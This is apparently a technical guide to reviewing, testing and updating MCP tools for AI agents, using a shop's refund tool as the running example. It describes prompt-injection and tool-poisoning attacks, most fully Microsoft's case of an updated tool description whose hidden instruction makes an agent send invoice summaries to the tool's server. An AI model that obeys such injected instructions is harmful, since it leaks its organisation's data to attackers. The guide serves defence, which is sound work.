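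There is less evidence about Google. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* lists Auto as the default mode, in which the model chooses between calling a function and answering in ordinary language. A separate mode, Validated, constrains the model's output, but the developer has to select it. dottxt, which sells a rival product for structured output, reported in February 2026 that Gemini silently ignores schema keywords it does not support, though Google may have changed this since. Silently ignoring a limit is riskier than Anthropic's refusal, because the developer gets no sign that the limit is gone. A developer can check quickly by sending a request likely to make the model exceed the limit.

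| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is strict mode the default? | Attempted in Responses, off in Chat Completions | No, each tool needs `strict: true` | No, Auto is the default |
| Main requirements | All fields required, objects closed | Objects closed | The developer selects Validated |
| If the schema does not fit | Error if `strict` is true; possible fallback in Responses if it is absent | Error | Ignores unsupported keywords, according to dottxt |

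Anthropic also limits a strict request to 20 strict tools, 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, with fields counted across all the tools. A schema written for OpenAI can reach the last limit quickly because it lists `null` as an alternative in each optional field. Anthropic advises developers to reserve strict mode for tools where a badly formed call would cause real problems.

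Even in strict mode, the output can break the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit halfway through a call. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes the same two exceptions. Claude may also change the capitalisation of an enumerated value without an error, so that "Conversation topic 3" becomes "Conversation Topic 3". The change typically affects the first letter after a space, so the shop's `not_delivered` is a safer choice. OpenAI disables strict mode when a fine-tuned model (a model the customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn.

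Given these exceptions, Anthropic's page on strict tool use goes too far in telling developers that they no longer need to validate and retry calls. Strict mode also applies only to calls that a model writes through that provider's interface, and a tool server may receive calls from other hosts, other models or an attacker's program.

### A check in the host

The host receives the model's call as data and can inspect it before the tool runs. If an outside company runs the tool server, the host is the last program the organisation controls. It can check the arguments against the published schema or a stricter one of its own, and it can block the call or ask the user before sending it. Its checks do not depend on the publisher's honesty, and it has access to the conversation, which the server normally does not.

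Model Context Protocol distinguishes requirements, marked MUST, from recommendations, marked SHOULD. Its security duties for clients, the parts of a host that communicate with servers, are recommendations:

| Tool servers must | Clients should |
|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
| Implement proper access controls | Show the inputs to the user before calling the server |
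| Limit how often callers use a tool | Validate results before passing them to the model |
| Clean up the output | Set time limits on calls |
| | Log tool use for audits |

The specification's list for clients does not include checking arguments against the schema, although it has rules for clients that do. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a host checks arguments. The reviewer can test this by sending the host a call with a value that the schema forbids and looking at what reaches the server.

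An organisation whose staff use several hosts can put the check in a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the hosts and the server. MCP lets a server mark a field, such as a database region, so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request. The proxy can then read that value without examining the rest of the call. The specification advises against marking passwords or personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers.

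The host can't check anything that depends on the server's records. It would probably let the test call through, because it has no record of who placed order 20418835. But it could prevent the mistake by following OpenAI's advice not to make the model fill in values the application already has. The shop's host could show customers a menu of their own orders and add the chosen number to the call, so the model couldn't swap digits. The host also can't check calls that reach the server by another route, so someone who sent a call straight to the server could still name any order.

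### Validation in the tool server

Every call passes through the tool server, whichever host or model produced it, so the server is the right place to check arguments against the full schema, including the six limits that Anthropic's strict mode does not support. A missing check is easy to overlook because the server still handles well-formed calls normally.

The server can also check rules that a schema cannot express, such as whether a parcel has left the warehouse or how many refunds a customer has had over the past day. A host could keep a count too, but only of the calls it sent.

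The reply to a rejected call affects what the model does next. MCP has two kinds of error. A *protocol error* reports a problem with the request itself, such as a tool name that doesn't exist. A *tool execution error* reports a problem the model may be able to fix, such as a value outside the permitted range. The model normally sees tool execution errors, so their text should name the rule that the call broke. In the specification's example, the error message includes both the rule that a departure date must be in the future and today's date.

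Schema validation accepts the test call. The server can also confirm that the order exists and has an item on line 1, but neither check involves the person making the request.

### Authorisation behind the tool

Authorisation compares the caller with the thing the call names. For the refund, the server can build the comparison into the query that finds the item:

```sql
SELECT price FROM order_items
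WHERE order_number = ? AND item = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The server fills in the first two question marks from the model's call and the last from the customer's login. For order 20418835 and customer 40178, the query returns no rows, so the server pays nothing. Of the five places, this is the first that reliably stops the test call.

The check works only because the model does not supply `customer_id`. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* similarly recommends that servers tie stored session data to a user ID taken from the login token, not from anything the client supplies.

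A token usually carries *scopes*, labels for the kinds of operation its holder may perform. A scope such as `refunds:write` would let a customer use the refund tool, but it does not specify which orders the customer may refund. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on scopes alone, without authorisation logic in the server, as a common mistake. Scopes can still limit what a stolen token can do. The guidance recommends starting with low-risk read permissions and requesting more only when the user first attempts a privileged operation.

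A developer could forget the `customer_id` condition in one query out of fifty. Row-level security in the database can protect against that mistake if the server identifies the customer to the database for each query.

The server should also return the same error for a missing order and another customer's order, for instance that the account has no order with that number. If it replied that order 20418835 belongs to somebody else, a caller could find out which order numbers are real by trying them in turn.

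### A sandbox around the tool's effects

Authorisation in the server's code cannot protect against a tool that does things its description leaves out, or one with a flaw that an argument can exploit. A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that the code can reach, whatever the arguments contain. MCP recommends sandboxing servers that run on a user's own machine, because they otherwise run with the client's privileges.

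The difficulty is that the right limits change from one task to the next. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, propose a solution developed at Brown University. Their example is a tool described as writing text to a file. Its code also reports the tool's name and the length of the text to an outside metrics service. That might be acceptable for a public project but not for a company's secret code. Their system handles such a tool in four steps:

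1. The tool's developer wraps each effect, such as writing a file or opening a connection, in a small sandbox that receives its rules as part of the call.
2. A program analyses the code without running it and lists every effect the tool can have. It also verifies that the effects go through sandboxes and that the code never alters the rules.
3. The client compares this list with a policy for the user's current task. If the tool has an effect that the policy forbids and no sandbox restricts, the client refuses the call.
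4. Otherwise the client sends the call with its rules, and the sandbox checks the actual path or address just before each effect.

The code analysis and the sandboxes cover each other's gaps. The analysis can detect the hidden report to the metrics service, but it cannot determine in advance which file the model will name, so on its own it would have to block harmless writes along with harmful ones. The sandbox can check the file name, but it protects only the parts of the code that use the sandbox.

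Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, a developer asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub, and in the harmful version the file contains a secret key. In another, the agent saves a file in the wrong folder. The third uses the tool with the hidden report.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
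|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a configuration file change that the developer had requested but let the secret key go to GitHub, because its rules could not vary with the task.

Six cases can illustrate the idea but are too few to measure how often it would fail. The researchers replayed recorded conversations and supplied a suitable policy for each one, although writing that policy may be the hardest part in practice. The prototype analyses only servers written in Rust, which is easier to analyse this way than Python or JavaScript. Tool developers also have to change their code, and the client needs proof that a remote server is running the code that the prototype analysed.

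Even so, the proposal's protection, unlike SpellSmith's, does not depend on the model heeding a warning or on the description being true, so it can hold even when an injected instruction has taken over the model. SpellSmith is much easier to adopt, because nobody has to change the server. An organisation that can do both could use warnings to reduce bad calls and a sandbox to contain the rest.

A sandbox of this kind would not stop the test call, because a refund tool has to contact the payment service and uses the same address whether it is refunding the right order or the wrong one. Adam and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with websites. Their prototype can allow or block a whole domain but cannot distinguish reading a post there from publishing one.

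### Asking a person to confirm

Some limits depend on what the user wants, which no record contains. MCP recommends that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that the user can notice any private data. It has a stricter rule for installing a local server, where the client must show the exact command it will run, including all arguments, without shortening it. The same standard makes sense for a sensitive call, because an order left out of a shortened list or a hidden part of a web address may be the reason the user should refuse.

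Information has to be understandable as well as complete. Few customers would spot the error in `"order_number": "20418835"`. The server's question is easier to judge because it names the item and the amount.

In the test call, a customer who had bought a lamp might notice if the question named a coffee machine. By then the shop would have revealed part of another customer's order, so the ownership check has to come before the question. Confirmation cannot replace that check because it shows only that the person at the screen agrees to an action, and a dishonest customer would approve a refund they had no right to.

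Frequent permission prompts also weaken the protection. Adam and colleagues point out that these prompts cause alert fatigue and rely on users understanding the consequences of, say, a shell command. A support worker who has approved forty address lookups in a morning will probably approve a refund just as quickly. The shop should let the lookups run without a prompt and enforce their limits in code.

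### Assigning the shop's limits

Each limit belongs at the last point before the harm where a program has the information to check it. Earlier checks are still useful, because they prevent wasted calls and give the model a chance to correct itself, but the limit should hold without them. For the refund tool, the shop might assign its limits like this:

| Limit | Where it must hold | What helps earlier |
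|---|---|---|
| The order number has eight digits | Validation in the server | Strict mode |
| The line number is between 1 and 50 | Validation in the server | An enumeration in strict mode |
| The order belongs to the customer | Authorisation in the server | A menu of the customer's own orders |
| A customer gets at most three automatic refunds a day | The server's record of refunds | A count in the host |
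| The tool contacts only the database and the payment service | A network sandbox | A review of the code |
| The customer wants this refund | A question with details from the server | A clear description |
| The agent offers a replacement before a refund | Nowhere, so it remains advisory | The description or the host's instructions |

The last limit can stay advisory because breaking it costs the shop a little money and harms nobody. If a serious limit is only advisory, the tool is not ready for approval.

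With a third-party server, the ownership check has to be enforced elsewhere, because the shop cannot add it to somebody else's code. The shop can ask the publisher for a separate credential for each customer that works only on that customer's orders. Otherwise, it would have to put its own program in front of the server to check who owns each order before passing on the call. If it can do neither, it should not give the tool to an agent that talks to customers.

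## Testing, approving and updating registry entries

Before a tool enters the organisation's registry, the reviewer should test it with the model, host and other tools that the agent will use. The reviewer must then record exactly what passed in the approval, because the publisher can change the tool later.

### Tests to run before approval

For the shop's `refund_item`, a small part of the test plan might look like this:

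| What the test covers | Example | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A request for this tool | "My lamp arrived in pieces and I want my money back" | The model calls `refund_item` with the right order and the reason `damaged` |
| A request that needs no refund | "How long do refunds take?" | The model answers without calling the tool |
| Arguments at the bounds | Lines 1 and 50 of a long test order | The server accepts both |
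| Arguments beyond the bounds | Lines 0 and 51, a seven-digit order number, an undeclared `amount` field | The server rejects each call and pays nothing |
| An injected instruction | A gift message that asks for a refund of the whole order | No refund takes place |
| Neighbouring tools | "I'd like to send this lamp back" | The model calls `start_return`, wherever that tool stands in the list |

The test requests should come from real customers' messages where possible, because a tool's author tends to write requests in the same words as the tool's description. Requests that almost call for the tool are more useful than unrelated ones. Few models would issue a refund when asked about the weather, but one might when a customer asks how refunds work. To submit a plugin to OpenAI's public directory, a developer must supply five cases in which the plugin should act, with the expected tools and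 results, and three in which it should not, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. These cases can show a reviewer that the plugin works, but eight are too few to measure how often it fails.

The tester can test arguments without a model by sending each value straight to the server. One call per value is usually enough because ordinary code gives the same answer every time. The tests should cover the bounds, a missing field, an empty string, every value in an enumeration and one value outside it. The tester should also log in as two test customers and have each one request a refund on the other's order.

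For injection tests, the tester lists every place where an outsider's text reaches the agent, such as gift messages, product reviews, web pages and the results of other tools. In each place, the tester plants an instruction with a harmless but visible effect, such as refunding a particular test item or copying a made-up code into a delivery note. The tester records separately whether the model attempted the call and whether money moved or data left the shop. Attempts will vary with the model and the wording, but the enforced limits should stop any movement of money or data, so if either occurs even once, a limit is missing. The tester should also run the same content without the instruction, because an agent that refuses everything would pass the injection tests.

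Finally, the tester runs the selection tests for all the agent's existing tools, both with and without the new tool. Even if a new tool passes its own tests, the agent can start choosing it for requests that used to go to an older one.

### What fuzzing found in public servers

Fuzzing means running a program automatically on large numbers of unusual inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that opens a file outside its permitted folder may finish normally and report success. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, present a fuzzer that looks for this kind of failure. It works in four steps:

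1. GPT-4.1 reads the tool's definition and selects suitable checks from a list of 74. A field described as a path inside a workspace, for example, gets a check that the tool stays inside the workspace.
2. The model writes about 11 starting calls that fit the schema. If this fails, a simpler program supplies fixed values, such as seven boundary values for a number, or every listed value of an enumeration and one unlisted value.
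3. The fuzzer varies these calls for 60 seconds per tool.
4. On Python servers, ToFu records the files, commands and network connections that the tool uses. On any server, it also checks whether the tool accepted a hostile value that it should have refused. Code makes these judgments, not the model.

Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools in total, and ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers checked these by hand, rejecting 103 as harmless and removing 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affected 343 tools on 118 servers (43%).

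| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| The tool returns hostile text without making it safe | 115 |
| The tool reaches a file outside its folder | 64 |
| The input can forge entries in a log | 58 |
| The server fetches a forbidden address | 7 |
| Private data leaves the server | 5 |
| The input runs a command | 3 |
| A temporary file remains | 1 |

The total overstates the danger somewhat. Returned text causes harm only if a browser or another program later interprets it, and forged log entries mainly hinder investigators. The 64 file bugs, a quarter of the total, are more serious.

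A clean result from a fuzzer should also be read with caution, because the fuzzer can miss bugs. In three identical runs, ToFu reported 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 of them appeared in all three. ToFu also cannot test code that it never reaches. On one server it ran all 123 tools, but only one returned a successful result, because the others failed at login. An organisation can help it reach more code by supplying test accounts and working databases. The organisation also has to test sequences of calls itself, since ToFu fuzzes tools one at a time.

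All such tests should run in a sandbox with disposable data. During the study, one server deleted files outside its workspace, and another started processes without limit on the researchers' machine.

### How many trials are enough

A model may respond differently to the same request, so one correct choice proves little. Suppose that a tool fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

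*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials closely approximates this limit. The last column below shows the chance of at least one failure in 50 calls if the true rate equals the limit.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed | Chance of a failure in 50 calls at that rate |
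|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A tool that fails in 1% of calls has a 74% chance of passing a test of 30 trials. If one of 300 trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The tester should then repair the fault and run the whole set again. Repeating the test until it passes by chance would make the calculation meaningless.

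The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred repeats of one request show only how the model handles that request, so the test set should contain many different requests. The assumption fails altogether for injection tests, because an attacker keeps trying until a message works rather than sending messages at random.

The bound also covers only failures that the test can detect. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool definitions and found none, which gives an upper bound of about 0.03% of servers. But the scanner looked for recognisable patterns, so the bound applies only to crude poisoning.

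Rare failures quickly become impractical to rule out by testing. Showing that a model makes the wrong refund less than once in 10,000 calls would take about 30,000 trials without a wrong refund. For a harmful action, it takes less work to enforce a limit in code and test that limit directly.

### Microsoft's account of an altered description

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack in which both a tool's approval and the handling of its update go wrong. A finance team builds an agent that helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. One of the agent's tools, from an outside company, checks bank details. The team's service owner reviews and approves the tool, but nobody does a separate security review.

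Later, a developer pushes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but its description now contains a hidden instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the result to the call as an extra parameter, supposedly to detect fraud. If the organisation's settings do not require a changed description to be approved again, the new text takes effect at once. When an analyst next asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary with the call, and the server returns a plausible answer.

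Microsoft presents this as a pattern rather than one incident. It reports that attackers used such techniques against enterprise agents in 2026, but names no victim and gives no count. It also sells many of the products it recommends as protection. The mechanism needs no special evidence, because it follows from letting a changed description reach the model without review.

A host that checked calls against the approved schema and rejected undeclared fields would have blocked the extra parameter. But the attacker could have avoided that check by asking for the summary in an existing text field, so the description needs a separate review. Microsoft advises organisations to review changes to a description as strictly as changes to the agent's system prompt.

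Microsoft classifies the attack as both tool misuse (ASI02) and an agentic supply chain vulnerability (ASI04). These categories come from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An organisation that already records its risks under OWASP's categories can file its tool reviews under them too.

### Who approves a tool and what the record holds

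Two people should sign the entry. The owner of the business process knows what the job requires and can accept the remaining risk. The security reviewer checks what the tool can reach, its code and its tests, and should not be the person who wrote or requested the tool. In Microsoft's example, only the process owner signed.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, with contributors including staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM. It calls for organisations to keep a list of approved servers with documented security reviews, and an inventory of each server's version, owner and purpose. It also calls for automatic searches for unapproved servers, regular renewal of approvals, and a procedure for removing servers completely. These practices are sensible, but the guidance gives no evidence that they work, and it does not state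 how often to renew an approval or which updates need a new one.

For each tool, the record should hold enough for somebody else to repeat the review:

- the publisher, the exact package version or network address, and a hash of the package if the organisation runs the server itself
- the complete definition as the running server returned it
- the account that the tool uses and what that account can reach
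- the model, the host and the other tools present during the tests
- the number of trials and failures in each group of tests
- any excess reach or advisory limit that the owner accepted, with the reason
- both signatures and the date of the next review

### A checklist for approval

| Check | Evidence | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A named job and a named owner | Nobody owns the tool, or an approved tool already does the job |
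| Source | The publisher's identity and the exact version | The reviewer cannot establish who publishes it |
| Reach | The account's permissions beside the job's needs | The account can do harm that the job does not require |
| Description | A comparison with the code and with neighbouring tools | It misstates an effect, or steers the model into calls the job does not need |
| Argument fields | The worst value that each field accepts | A value could do serious harm, and only words forbid it |
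| Undeclared fields | Test calls and a search of the code | The server acts on a field that the schema does not name |
| Ownership | Tests with two accounts | One customer can reach another's data |
| Selection | Trials with the full list of tools | Wrong calls exceed the rate that the owner set before the test |
| Injected instructions | Planted text in every outside source | Any test moves money, changes data or leaks it without authority |
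| Irreversible actions | A trial in the real host | The action runs without a confirmation that the user can understand |
| Updates | The stored definition and the host's settings | New tools or changed definitions reach the model without approval |
| Withdrawal | A trial run | Nobody can switch the tool off quickly |

Many rejections will lead to a repair instead of a final refusal. For example, if a tool can access too much, giving it an account with fewer permissions may fix the problem. The reviewer then repeats the tests that depend on that access.

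### What public registries check

A listing in a public registry can help establish a server's source, but it establishes little else. The official MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the packages and the marketplaces that copy its entries, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities.

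Proof of ownership does not show that the owner is the company a user has in mind. In late 2025, Errico and colleagues found two packages named `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, although Slack had no official MCP server at the time.

The commercial directories check more. Anthropic reviews submissions to its directories for safety, security and compatibility, and continues to review them while they are listed. OpenAI verifies the publisher's identity and control of the server's domain, and its staff can try the test cases with a demonstration account. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists the common reasons for rejection: a server that reviewers cannot reach, test cases that produce wrong results, personal data that the privacy policy does not mention, and annotations that do not match what the tool does, such as a read-only label on a tool that sends email.

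OpenAI used to lock the names, signatures and descriptions of published tools until the developer submitted the app for another review, according to *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a post on its developer forum. It now scans published servers daily and releases new and changed definitions once they pass automated checks. Developers can therefore fix a poor description much sooner, but an organisation that approved a plugin in March may be running definitions in June that no person has read. The requirements do not specify what the automated checks look for.

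A directory's checks cannot cover the account an organisation will give a tool or the job its agent will do. Reviewers can use these checks to shorten the list of candidates, but should still complete the organisation's own checklist. Organisations with their own tools also need a private registry, because the official one does not accept servers that only a restricted group can reach.

### Detecting a changed definition

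Kraishan also measured how much entries in the official registry change. In August 2026 the registry contained 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those 8,900, 51.1% changed their description, packages or network addresses between versions, and 40.6% made at least one change that left every identifier the same. Many of these changes were rewritten server descriptions, which may be harmless. But 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed them. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan accepts, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

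None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, so an organisation has to keep its own copies to tell whether a definition has changed.

The usual method is to store a *hash*, a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, any change to the text in practice changes the hash. The program should first put the fields of each definition into a fixed order, because JSON allows the same content in different orders. It should then hash each tool's definition separately, so that a change to one does not flag them all.

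The hash has to cover the whole definition: the name, title, description, input and output schemas, annotations and any other data the server attaches. The scanner mcp-scan once hashed only the description. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) widened a test tool's schema without changing its description, and version 0.4.2 of the scanner gave no warning. If the server also supplies general instructions for the model, these need a hash too.

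### Deciding which updates need a new review

A hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. Developers often treat an update as safe if it is *backward compatible*, meaning that every call that worked before still works. Ameur and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for an approval. For example, Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, had a tool that accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a free-text field named `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, but a rule written for one shell's commands might no longer cover what the agent could run.

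For an approval, the test has to run in the other direction. Every call that the new schema accepts must be one that the old schema already accepted. Suppose the shop's developers add a value to the enumeration in `refund_item`:

```json
"reason": { "enum": ["not_delivered", "damaged", "wrong_item", "other", "goodwill"] }
```

The new schema accepts a call with `goodwill` that the old one rejects. That is enough to require a review, and the reviewer would find out what the server does with the new value. The server might pay without checking whether the parcel arrived.

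Now suppose they add an optional field instead:

```json
"refund_to": { "type": "string" }
```

Old calls omit `refund_to` and still work. But the new schema accepts `"refund_to": "new_card"`, which the old schema rejects because it forbids undeclared fields. This change also needs a review, and probably a rejection, because the shop had decided that refunds should go only to the original card.

The same test sorts most other changes:

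| Change to `refund_item` | Do old calls still work? | Does the schema accept anything new? | New review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reason` gains a value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new optional field, undeclared fields forbidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `reason` becomes optional | Yes | Yes, a call without it | Yes |
| The highest line number falls from 50 to 20 | Not all | No | No, but repeat the tests |
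| Only the description changes | Yes | No | Yes, because the model reads it |
| A stated default changes | Yes | No | Yes, because an omitted field may now mean something else |

The test misses newly declared fields if the old schema allowed undeclared ones. Such a schema already accepted `refund_to` with any value, so declaring the field adds nothing to what the schema accepts. But the model can now see the field and will start to fill it in. This could be the normal case, since every schema in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's sample allowed undeclared fields. The organisation should either disallow undeclared fields in its schemas before approval or treat every newly named field as a reason for review.

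Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 580 backward-compatible changes to individual tools' input schemas, and 412 of these (71%) allowed new input. They judged that at least 76 added or widened a field that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how an action runs. Most of the clear cases came from two packages, so the figures show that such changes happen but not how common they are across MCP.

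They also counted how many new approvals different rules would have required for tools that already existed:

| Rule for a new approval | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| The schema or the tool's hints allow more than before | 645 |
| Old calls stop working | 617 |

Ameur and colleagues propose the third rule, which requires hardly more approvals than the fourth, and the fourth would have let all 412 widening changes through. However, their rule ignores descriptions. Another 807 of the changes affected only a description or title, so an organisation that also reviews those would face roughly 1,450 approvals or more, at most about a quarter fewer than with a plain hash. The comparison is still useful for deciding how much work a change needs. A reviewer can read a new description beside the old one in a minute, but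 has to trace a new field through the code.

### Checking automatically whether one schema contains another

Software can compare two schemas, but not always correctly. Ameur and colleagues tested a program named jsonsubschema on small schemas for which they could work out the right answer, and it wrongly reported containment in 37 of 314 pairs. One cause was a simple bug in how it handled true-or-false fields. If the old schema allowed only `true` and the new one allowed both values, the program could miss the difference. Fixing this bug left nine errors.

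The researchers then added a second check, which generates calls that fit the new schema and tests them against the old one. If the old schema rejects any of these calls, the new schema accepts calls that the old one did not. With this addition, the checker made no false reports of containment in the test. Without it, the checker missed all six changes that widened schemas with conditions.

Even so, an earlier version of the full rule silently approved 27 of 330 changes that gave the agent more freedom. Most of these 27 changes removed a field that was required or had a default, which left its value up to the server. The researchers have since fixed this. An organisation that automates the comparison should have a person review every case the program cannot decide, and should keep a few changes known to give the agent more freedom for testing the program.

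### New tools, change notices and cached lists

Testing and approving an entry is useless if the host never checks the approval. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products in September 2026 and could determine how six of them handle a widened schema. None of the six asked for a new approval. VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval stays valid after any change to the schema.

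Hosts that enable new tools automatically create a larger gap. If a user approves a whole server, its publisher can add an unreviewed tool without changing any of the reviewed ones. New tools are common. The releases that Ameur and colleagues studied added 907 tools and made 2,004 changes to existing ones. Microsoft advises organisations to turn off the "Allow all" setting on MCP connections and enable only the tools that an agent needs. Tools added later should stay off until they pass review.

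The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends, but does not require, that a server send `notifications/tools/list_changed` to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. This notice does not protect anyone by itself. It does not include what changed, so the client has to request the whole list again and compare it with the old one, and a hostile publisher has good reason not to send the notice at all.

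Servers can also attach a lifetime to the list, so that a client may keep a copy instead of requesting it before each use. The specification's example lifetime is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. When the copy expires, the client receives any changed definitions, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. If the shop removes a dangerous tool from its registry, a host with a cached list may keep offering it to the model, so the shop also has to block calls to the tool.

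In a safer design, the host, or a gateway in front of the server, gives the model approved tool definitions from the organisation's own store instead of the list that the server currently publishes. It fetches the published list regularly, but only to check for changes. If a tool has changed, it keeps the old definition or suspends the tool until somebody decides whether to approve the change. Ameur and colleagues built a proxy that hides suspended tools from the model and checks every call against the approved schema. The proxy added about half a millisecond per call.

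OpenAI's directory works in a similar way. In its example, a developer adds a `create_note` tool, gives an existing `search` tool a new `folder` parameter, and deletes `archive_note`. The next scan removes the deleted tool at once. If `create_note` passes the checks and the change to `search` does not, users get the new tool and keep the old definition of `search`, without `folder`. But OpenAI stores only the definition, so calls still go to the developer's live server, where the new code is already running.

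### Changes behind an unchanged definition

A publisher can change what a tool does without editing its definition. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly sent the attackers a copy of every message. Sending those copies requires no extra fields in the tool's definition.

Version numbers do not always reveal these changes either. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 on, seven tools kept returning results that differed from those at the start, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its results should change, but hostile code could also change a tool's results without changing the version number.

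If the organisation runs the server itself, it can prevent most unnoticed changes by installing one exact version of the package and checking its hash. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends doing the same for the server's dependencies, instead of accepting any version within a range. If the publisher runs the server, the organisation cannot control which version runs. It can repeat some of the approval tests every day and investigate unexpected results, but the publisher could recognise the test calls and behave well only for those. The main protection is then to limit what the tool receives and what its account can do.

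### Handling an update

For a server that the shop runs itself, an update might go through these steps:

1. Install the new version beside the old one, with test accounts, and fetch its complete list of tools.
2. Compare the hashes. Leave any new tool switched off, and send changed descriptions, newly named fields and wider schemas to the reviewer.
3. Compare the code of the two versions, even if every definition is identical.
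4. Repeat the approval tests, including those for neighbouring tools.
5. Record the decision, then release the new version to a small share of conversations before the rest.
6. Keep the old version ready. If something goes wrong, restore the code and the definitions together, because an old definition may not fit new code.

A security repair should not wait for the next scheduled meeting. If the shop cannot review the repair within a day or so, and the flaw could do serious harm, it can suspend the tool until the review is done.

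The same tests are needed after some changes outside the server, such as a new model, a different host, an account with broader access, another tool in the agent's list, or a new owner or network address for the server.

Reviewers need time to make these decisions. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests over 21 months could lead users to approve without reading. The shop should therefore send requests to its reviewers rather than to whichever employee is using the agent. It can also reduce the number of requests by removing tools that nobody uses.
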